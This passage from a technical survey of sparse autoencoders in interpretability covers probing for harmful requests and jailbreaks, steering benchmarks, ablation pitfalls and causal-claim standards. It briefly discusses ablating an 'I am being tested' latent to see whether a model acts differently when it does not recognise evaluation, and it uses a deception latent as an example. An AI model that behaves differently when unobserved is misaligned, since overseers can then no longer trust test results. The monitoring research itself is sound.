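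SAEs also seemed good at exposing faults in datasets. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent was active on ungrammatical text. It was also active on many sentences labelled "grammatical", most of which really were ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label 25% of the time. On these disputed sentences, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. Over all the sentences the two had about the same accuracy, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the rest. Logistic regression also exposed mislabelled sentences when the researchers checked which "grammatical" ones it rejected.

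In another dataset, of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and people's with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues reached the same conclusion without an SAE. They ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most to punctuation.

Even so, Kantamneni and Engels found the SAE much easier to use for this work, because its latents already had descriptions online. They also think their baseline could miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important clue. However, the descriptions need checking, since the best latent for recognising places in Italy (AUC 0.989) was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

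### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task that matters for safety, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), and the jailbreaks in the test set differed from those in the training set. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in an alarming text.

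Probes using only a few SAE latents generalised worse than an ordinary linear probe, although the researchers had expected them to generalise well because they had less room to pick up accidental clues. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set, and probes with up to 50 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on shifted data. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

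Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions and compared them with probes on the original activations. They found that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

| SAE | Loss of AUC on familiar test data | Loss of AUC on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A test on familiar data alone would have suggested that almost nothing was missing.

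Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the network, especially as people disagree about what counts as harmful. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have represented accidental clues just as clearly as the real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones.

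Synthetic data help separate these explanations. In SynthSAEBench, every property is a single direction by construction, so the first explanation cannot apply. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that ordinary probes still beat the best SAE's latents there. Imperfect dictionaries alone can therefore produce such a gap, although the vagueness of "harmful" may add to it in DeepMind's test.

DeepMind's test made it hard for an SAE to beat the baseline, for two reasons. The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so the test could show that an SAE was worse but hardly that it was better. The linear probe also benefited from the SAE, because Smith and colleagues had used the SAE's latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, including the question marks described earlier.

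The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have been enough to change their priorities, but other teams had reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

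This result is strong evidence against using those SAEs to flag harmful requests. It is much weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because someone with thousands of labelled prompts can find a useful direction for this task without a dictionary. Losing to a simpler method would count for more on a task that does need a dictionary, such as listing unexpected differences between two sets of prompts.

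### Studies where SAE classifiers did well

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the whole dictionary. The regression detected toxic text in five languages with F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for a probe on the raw activations.

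They also tried to predict whether Gemma-2-9B's chat version would answer a question correctly, using only the question and its context. Latents from the much smaller 2B model did nearly as well as latents from the 9B model itself, so small models could be useful for monitoring large ones. The result also shows that such a prediction is weak evidence about mechanism, since nothing inside the small model produces the large model's answers.

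The probe on raw activations used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used information from every token. The same mismatch inflated the SAE win rate in Kantamneni and colleagues' first comparison. It may not fully explain the SAE classifier's advantage, because Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifier also beat one based on word counts, which does use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried turning latents into ones and zeros, and found no significant benefit.

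Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that nobody can yet say why the two studies disagree. Both studies combine information across tokens, so that alone cannot explain the disagreement, and they differ in their data, choice of latents and classifiers. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary one of these at a time and include ordinary probes with the same labels and tuning.

The studies also test different claims. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) notes that fitting a classifier to a whole dictionary answers a different question from sparse probing. A classifier that uses 16,000 latents together can score well even if no single latent represents toxicity. In Gallifant and colleagues' tests across languages, classifiers with only 10–50 latents had a higher average F1 than those with the full dictionary, though the full dictionary had the best individual results.

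Linear probes also have weaknesses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests new combinations of known concepts. For example, the training data might include concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, while the test data includes concepts 1 and 3 together. When there were more concepts than dimensions, both linear probes and SAEs failed on the new combinations. In a small synthetic example, a method that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input recovered the concepts. So a dictionary might still help where a linear probe cannot, if a better method than the usual one-step encoder computes the code.

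### Finding properties nobody specified

In all these tests, someone chose the property in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains the negative results, since an SAE loses information that a classifier could use. But an SAE, unlike a linear probe, can produce a list of properties that nobody has thought of.

Their main example of such a use is a method for generating hypotheses from text, described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and the number of clicks each received. An SAE is trained on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, and the latents that best predict the outcome are selected. A language model then describes each selected latent. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" becomes a hypothesis about what attracts clicks.

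The baselines included topic models, short word sequences and direct prompting of a language model. On synthetic data with known answers, the method beat them by at least 0.06 in F1. On real data, Movva and colleagues report about twice as many statistically significant findings, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models. The five researchers who developed the method also wrote the position paper, so tests by other teams would add more support.

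Peng and colleagues have a good answer to the worry that latents are unreliable. Suppose a "surprise" latent is active on only half of the headlines that express surprise. It would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest the hypothesis that surprise increases clicks. A researcher can then test that hypothesis without the SAE, by having people or a language model mark surprise in new headlines and checking whether those headlines get more clicks. This test catches false hypotheses, but it can't recover ones that were never proposed. A latent that misses half its cases will have a weaker correlation with clicks, so the selection step may pass it over.

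Selecting among thousands of latents is a problem here too, because some will predict the outcome in the original data by chance. One remedy is to test on new texts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead keeps all the features, whether or not they predict the outcome, and uses statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

Confounding variables can also produce misleading findings. In a study of congressional speeches, Movva and colleagues found a latent about North Dakota, which might predict a speaker's party simply because of who represented that state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by letting researchers name such variables beforehand and selecting only latents that still predict the outcome after controlling for them.

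Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE to compare collections of text. They run every text through one language model and look for latents that are active in a larger share of texts in one collection than in another. They first tested this on collections with known differences. A language model rated how well the top five latents matched the known difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average rating was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice.

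They then compared different AI models' answers to the same prompts and found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other models. A separate language model checked each suggested difference against the texts, as Peng and colleagues recommend. Baselines that used only language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, but a language model that read the texts directly found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

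These results are better evidence for SAEs than a narrow win in classification would be, because the tasks make real use of a large dictionary. But Jiang and colleagues adapted the baselines themselves from an earlier method, and a better baseline might close the gap, as happened with probes. The findings are also about the texts. A latent in the reader model can show that Grok-4 asks for clarification without showing anything about how either model computes its answers.

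### Auditing classifiers and choosing training data

Two studies from 2026 extend this to practical work on other models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining a trained classifier, and demonstrates it on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. An SAE with 6,144 latents, eight of them active at a time, describes the classifier's activations. The tool ranks the latents by the classifier's predictions and errors on the articles that activate them. A user might find a latent that activates on sports articles about team finances and see that the model makes unusually many mistakes on them. This would be useful to know even if the latent played no part in causing the mistakes, but the user would have to find their cause to fix them.

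Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, use SAE concepts to choose a small set of images for training a classifier. If $x_{i,c}$ is the value of concept $c$ in image $i$, the basic score for a set $S$ is

$$F(S) = \sum_c \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_{i,c}\Big)$$

The logarithm gives more weight to concepts that the set lacks. An image with a value of 1 for some concept adds 0.69 to the score if the concept is new to the set, but only 0.01 if the total for that concept is already 99. The full method also gives an image credit for concepts that its neighbours share, which keeps isolated, unusual images from dominating the set.

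The table shows results with 10% of the training images. For Waterbirds and Spawrious, where backgrounds give misleading clues, the figures are the classifier's accuracy on its worst group of images.

| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.6% | 61.0% |
| NABirds | 42.9% | 39.7% |
| Spawrious | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 23.9% | 26.0% |

The method's gain on Waterbirds is large, but the method was not the best in every test. The next-best method on Waterbirds, SDM, also selects images by SAE concepts but uses a different rule. SDM scored only half a point higher than the best method without an SAE, which scored 60.5%. Using SAE concepts was therefore not enough to produce the large gain, and much of it probably came from the method's own selection rule.

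## Testing features by steering and ablation

A latent can predict a property well even if the model doesn't use it. To find out what the latent does, a researcher has to change it while the model runs and see how the output changes.

### Editing one latent

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be an activation, $\mathbf{z}$ the SAE's code for it, $D$ the matrix of decoder directions and $\mathbf{b}$ the decoder's bias. The reconstruction is $\mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}$, and the reconstruction error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z})$. The obvious way to edit a latent is to change the code to $\mathbf{z}'$ and put $\mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}'$ in place of the activation. But this also removes $\mathbf{e}$, so the output could change even if $\mathbf{z}'$ and $\mathbf{z}$ were the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

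$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} + D(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowers this to 0.50, and also setting the latent to zero lowers it to 0.48. The total drop is 0.12, but the reconstruction causes 0.10 of it. Comparing 0.48 with 0.50 is better, but it measures the latent's effect in a damaged model, where the effect may differ from that in the original.

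Keeping the error can also hide an effect, because the error may contain some of the property the researcher wants to remove. In the four-latent example, the third number in the activation was 1.0, but shrinkage reduced latent 4 to 0.8, so ablating that latent leaves the number at 0.2. If later layers need only a trace of the property, the output may not change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

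### Controls for an edit

An edit that changes the output as expected is still weak evidence for a label. Four controls make it stronger.

- **Equally large edits in other directions.** Many large edits can lower a model's accuracy or stop it from refusing requests. The latent's effect should be clearly greater than the effect of random directions and of other latents.
- **Off-target effects.** An edit that makes a model write French might also make it forget the question.
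- **Edits of natural size.** Values far above any that the latent takes on real text can produce activations that no text would produce. The model's behaviour there is poor evidence about its ordinary behaviour.
- **Fresh prompts.** A researcher who picks the latent and the steering strength on one set of prompts should measure the effect on another.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score from such an experiment as an average over stated populations of prompts and edits, so changing either population changes the claim. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee's basic formula requires 738 tests to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. A researcher who monitors the results and stops when they look good needs a wider margin, about 0.11 for the same 738 tests. Asiaee also gives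 a method that needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

Off-target effects can be large even when a latent seems very specific. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents predicted only one of these properties. The researchers then steered the latent that correlated best with each value of a property, such as past tense, and used probes on the model's last layer to see what changed. Their selectivity score divides the size of the intended effect by the sum of the effects on the other properties. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two models and three SAE designs, so the combined side effects were usually larger than the intended effect.

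The sum covers up to nine values of the other properties, so a typical single side effect was smaller than the intended effect. Mueller and colleagues also set each latent to five times its highest natural value, and weaker steering might have been more selective. Interactions between latents do not explain the side effects, since steering two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

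### Steering benchmarks

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model bring up a concept. They took descriptions from existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 chat models, 500 for each of four layers. The steered model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, and a language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The ratings were for how well the answer included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The score is their harmonic mean:

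$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of (2, 1, 2) give a score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so ratings of (2, 2, 0) give 0 even though their ordinary average is 1.33. A model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores 0, however prominent the concept is.

One baseline, prompting, instructs the model to include the concept. Another, difference-in-means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues used only 144 texts per concept for training. They chose each method's steering strength using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

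Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, one of the simplest steering methods. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a single direction from labelled examples, was the only activation-based method that came close to prompting and finetuning.

AxBench took its concepts from the SAEs' own labels, but this did not necessarily favour SAEs. Automated labels usually describe the text that activates a latent, whereas AxBench tested whether the latent could produce such text. A latent can fail this test because its label is wrong about its effects, even if the label is right about its inputs and the latent would steer well towards a different concept.

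In one example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), a latent was strongly active on tokens such as "primary", but steering it hard just made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent, chosen for its effect on the output, produced coherent text when steered. The paper's output score measures that effect with a single run of the model and needs no examples of the concept. Mueller and colleagues report that the latents that detect a concept are almost entirely different from those that control it. Researchers who want to steer a model should therefore choose latents by their effects on the output.

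Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combined this score with labels from people. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and discarded latents with low output scores. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent on 15 instructions, where AxBench had used five. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but still did worse than prompting. They say prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since the developers trained the model to follow instructions, but accept that the comparison matters in practice.

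This result partly answers AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so it shows that some latents steer well, but not that a latent with a given label usually will. Their method also needs labelled data, which weakens one of the main reasons for using an SAE.

Steering with more latents doesn't reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents and steered with the top $k$. The success rate didn't rise consistently with $k$ under any of the rankings. Beyond some point, latents with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the useful ones.

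The gap between SAEs and simple directions was especially large in a test of output language. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) steered models into 32 languages, using the same 70 open-ended questions in each. Each method's score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answers were in the right language and how relevant they were. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a difference-in-means direction in the model's own activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version of the method scored 42.3. Here the simple direction also beat prompting in English, which scored 67.7.

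Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against blaming the dictionary for the whole gap. Direct steering worked best at layer 20 and SAE steering at layer 25, and SAEs were available for only five layers. The paper also gives two values for the best SAE steering strength, 5 and 15. Reconstruction error does not explain the gap, because the SAE edit preserved the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The result favours the simple direction as a complete method, but a test of the dictionary itself would need to use the same layer and the same amount of tuning for both methods.

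### Changing one fact

Steering a concept into a text is a loose test because many edits could do it. *RAVEL* (2024) sets the narrower task of changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others, as in the Paris and Tokyo edit described earlier.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on SAEBench's version of this test. An edit that replaced every fact about Paris with the corresponding fact about Tokyo should also score about 0.5, because it would change the target fact but change all the others too. A score near 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a method can separate the attributes.

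RAVEL originally compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best method was a version of distributed alignment search that learned from several attributes at once. Distributed alignment search uses labelled examples to learn which part of an activation to swap. It is a demanding baseline for an SAE because it is trained directly for the edit that the test measures, but it is still a fair baseline for someone who knows in advance which attribute to change.

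### Why activity does not determine an edit's effect

Researchers usually find latents to edit by checking when each one is active on natural prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this evidence does not in general determine an edit's effect.

Suppose natural prompts produce only the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and a model's output equals the first number. Another model, whose output is the first number minus five times the second number, would behave identically on these prompts. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activation raises the output by 0.6 in the first model but lowers it by 3.4 in the other. No statistic calculated from the natural prompts can distinguish the two models, so none can show even whether the edit will raise or lower the output. Guo and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever the average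 edit lies partly along a direction in which natural activations never vary, unless we know something else about how the model responds.

In their data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, partly because they grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group. Larger groups would cover more directions.

A researcher with access to the model can solve the problem by computing a gradient, which gives the change in output for a small step in any direction. If $F$ is the output, such as the log probability of the right answer, and $\Delta$ is the edit, the estimated effect is

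$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \cdot \nabla F]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. They compare it with $\rho$, the change that a linear probe would predict from natural prompts, and split the difference into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

$$s = \mathbf{v}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\beta} - \boldsymbol{\gamma}), \qquad c = (\mathbf{v} - \bar{\mathbf{u}})\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma}, \qquad e = \mathbb{E}[(\Delta - \bar{\mathbf{u}})\cdot(\nabla F - \boldsymbol{\gamma})]$$

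Here $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the average edit, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ the average gradient, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ the slope from regressing the output on the whole activation. The edit changes the probe's reading by some amount, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies a change of that amount on natural prompts.

- The Stein residual, $s$, compares the slope across prompts with the slope at each prompt. Suppose the output is high for one group of prompts and low for another, but flat around every prompt in both. A probe finds a slope between the groups, although a small edit has no effect.
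- The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when other parts of the activation usually change along with the latent but the edit leaves them alone. Suppose two numbers are always equal and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but editing the first does nothing.
- The edit–gradient covariance, $e$, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Suppose an ablation removes 10 from one prompt in ten, and only that prompt has a gradient, equal to 1. The average effect is −1, but multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives −0.1. This term is zero for steering that adds the same vector to every prompt.

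Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical measure of importance selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the latent it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required their method to do well, so it only illustrates the point.

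The main evidence comes from ten kinds of task and four models. The experiments ablated one latent at a time and compared the actual change in the output with the two predictions. Errors are given in standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

| Model | Sign right, gradient | Sign right, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
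| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe did worse than chance because it read only the last token. Many latents were inactive there, so it predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign. They also tried probes that read an average over all tokens. These almost never predicted zero, and their signs matched the gradient's for 46–66% of latents in three models and about 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. A fairer probe therefore did much better than the table suggests, but it still predicted signs poorly in three of the four models.

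Gradients reliably predict the effect of an edit only when the edit is fairly small. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the gradient identified the latent with the strongest steering effect per unit of change. It did in all 28 when they steered by one standard deviation, which is close to what a gradient measures by definition. It did in 16 when they steered by the latent's highest natural value, and in only 5 at five times that value. Random choice would be right in about 3. Predictions can also fail when many latents change at once. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradient predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten latents would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

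The method also affects which latents a researcher would pick. In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the statistical measure from the Turkish example in 23 combinations, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out zero. A larger effect is not necessarily better, since someone correcting a single answer may prefer an edit that changes little else.

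### Edits that work by an unused route

An edit can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Because of it, even a perfect prediction of an edit's effect does not show that the model normally works the way the prediction assumed.

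The three-number example given earlier showed this for copying activity from one input to another. Steering and ablation can mislead in the same way. Suppose a latent's direction combines two others:

- The number $a$ is 1 on French text and 0 on English text, but later layers ignore it.
- The number $b$ is 0 on all natural text, but later layers would respond to it.

The model's tendency to write French is $b + r$, where $r$ is a separate signal that is 1 on French text and 0 on English text. The latent's direction is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ in terms of $a$ and $b$ and does not involve $r$.

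| Prompt and edit | $a$ | $b$ | $r$ | Tendency to write French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English, direction added | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| French, no edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French, latent ablated | 0.64 | −0.48 | 1 | 0.52 |

The latent has a value of 0.6 on French text and 0 on English text, so it detects French perfectly. Steering it makes the model produce French, and ablating it makes French less likely. A gradient would correctly predict both effects. But the model's ordinary choice of language depends entirely on $r$.

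Testing the two parts separately shows that changing $a$ has no effect, while changing $b$ does. But $b$ never varies on natural text, so it cannot explain the model's normal behaviour. In a real model, a researcher would first have to find these two parts, which may be difficult. Makelov and colleagues conclude that such edits need further evidence to support them, not that they are unsuitable for interpretability.

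Ablation can also make a latent look unimportant when the model does use it, because a redundant route produces the same output. Suppose a model has two routes to French output, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and its tendency to write French is $r_1 + r_2$ up to a maximum of 1. On a French prompt both are 1. Ablating either one changes nothing, and the gradient for a small reduction in either is zero, although the model uses both. Ablating both stops the French output, and turning on either one alone in an English prompt also reveals its effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a latent is unimportant, especially if feature splitting has spread the property over several latents.

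Someone who only wants French text and has checked the side effects can largely ignore this. It matters a great deal when someone ablates an "I am being tested" latent to learn how a model would behave if it did not recognise a test. If the edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use, the resulting behaviour may differ from what the model would do in that situation.

### What causal claims require

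Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than steering and ablation experiments can support. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarize their argument as "Validation is not identification." A successful edit validates a prediction, but it identifies the mechanism only if further assumptions hold, for example that the edit did not activate a pathway that is normally inactive, or that the dictionary's directions are the ones the model itself uses, not a rotation of them. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they were false.

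The Makelov example proves the logical point, but the evidence that researchers neglect it is weaker. Lin and Liu found no section devoted to identification assumptions in ten papers they chose themselves, although six of the papers discussed some of these assumptions. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which could hardly have revealed a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (kappa was only 0.26). Lin and Liu attribute this to unclear papers, but unclear coding rules could also have caused it.

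Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates three types of claim. They illustrate it with a model's refusals:

- *Association:* an activation predicts whether the model refuses.
- *Intervention:* changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
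- *Counterfactual:* on a particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, a particular change would have made the model refuse.

Evidence for one type of claim does not establish the next. A successful intervention also does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks.

Researchers can test a counterfactual about a fully specified edit by running the same prompt again with the activation changed and checking whether the model refuses. For such edits, Joshi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test, such as what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful. The researcher would need to know which change to the activation corresponds to recognising harm, and that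 is what is in doubt.

They also reply to researchers who would rather judge methods by whether they work. They argue that success on a set of test prompts gives no reason to expect success elsewhere unless someone can say what has to stay the same. Suppose every positive sentence in the data is about science. A latent that tracks sentiment and one that tracks science will then behave identically, and testing on such data cannot tell them apart. A practical researcher could accept this and test on more varied prompts, without stating any theory of the mechanism. That is often easier, but it works only if the researcher can guess which variations matter, and a stated assumption helps the researcher guess.

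Some claims therefore need more stated assumptions than others. A researcher can support "Adding this direction at this strength made the model write French on 80% of a random sample of these prompts" with little more than careful measurement. The claim "This is how the model represents French" also depends on assumptions about the dictionary and about alternative routes, and an intervention can support it only as far as the researcher has tested those assumptions.

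## Comparing the kinds of evidence: where they agree and disagree

Suppose the values of a latent labelled "deception" match those of a probe for deception, and people call the same texts deceptive. This agreement between tests makes the label more credible, but only if the tests would not all make the same mistake.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. An anxiety questionnaire, for example, measures both anxiety and how people answer questionnaires. To separate the two influences, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate all the correlations among the scores.

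One of their examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. That test was unreliable (0.28), but a perfect underlying correlation would still have appeared as about 0.48. The 0.74 may therefore reflect children giving good ratings to classmates they liked, rather than courteous children usually being honest.

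For convergent evidence, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. For discriminant evidence, Campbell and Fiske make three further demands:

- These correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method.

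### A matrix for deception and sarcasm

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher measures deception and sarcasm in the same texts using an SAE latent for each concept, a probe on the raw activations, and human ratings. Each score is a weighted sum of the concept it should measure, the amount of exaggerated wording, and random noise.

| Score | Weight on its concept | Weight on exaggeration |
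|---|---|---|
| Deception latent | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Sarcasm latent | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Deception probe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sarcasm probe | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| People's ratings (both concepts) | 0.8 | 0 |

Across the texts, deception and sarcasm correlate at 0.2, and exaggeration is uncorrelated with both. If every score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores is the product of their concept weights (times 0.2 if the concepts differ) plus the product of their exaggeration weights. For the deception latent and the deception probe, the correlation is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66.

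The researcher doesn't know the weights and sees only the correlations. In the matrix, D is deception and S is sarcasm. Entries in bold are correlations between different methods of measuring the same concept, and those in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Latent D | Latent S | Probe D | Probe S | People D | People S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent D | (0.65) | | | | | |
| Latent S | 0.40 | (0.61) | | | | |
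| Probe D | **0.66** | 0.37 | (0.72) | | | |
| Probe S | 0.34 | **0.62** | 0.32 | (0.65) | | |
| People D | **0.32** | 0.10 | **0.48** | 0.11 | (0.64) | |
| People S | 0.06 | **0.48** | 0.10 | **0.56** | 0.13 | (0.64) |

The bold cells give the convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence comes from comparing them with the plain cells. (The demand about patterns needs at least three concepts, so this matrix cannot test it.)

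The deception latent correlates at 0.66 with the deception probe but at only 0.32 with people's ratings of deception, which is lower than its 0.40 correlation with the sarcasm latent. Without those ratings, it would look good, because its correlations with the sarcasm latent and the sarcasm probe (0.34) are both well below 0.66. The weights explain the poor match with people's ratings, since exaggeration contributes 0.42 of the 0.66 and deception only 0.24.

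The researcher could suspect this without knowing the weights. Deception and sarcasm correlate at 0.40 when latents measure both, and at 0.34 or 0.37 when a latent measures one and a probe the other. When people rate one and a latent measures the other, the correlation drops to 0.06 or 0.10. Replacing a latent with a probe hardly changes the correlation, so the two are nearly the same method here, as expected given that both read the same activations. A probe can also share a method with people's ratings if the same people labelled its training data.

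Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. By this standard, some of the agreement between people and language models is closer to evidence of reliability. In Paulo and Belrose's study, for example, people and language models largely agreed about which latents were easy to interpret, but they all did the same odd-one-out task.

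*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in research that measures social concepts such as novelty with text embeddings, which mix the concept with topic, style and length. One remedy it proposes is to have a language model remove only the concept from each text, then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. In the example, the rewrite would remove the deception and keep the exaggeration, so the subtraction would cancel the exaggeration's contribution to the latent's score. This works only if the rewrite changes nothing but the concept.

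### A precedent with gaps in the matrix

Researchers rarely have a full matrix, which needs every concept measured by every method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the idea to 56 AI benchmarks that nobody had designed as a set. They sorted the benchmarks into eleven concepts, such as reasoning and bias, and ranked 53 models on each benchmark. They compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks for the same concept with the average between benchmarks for different concepts.

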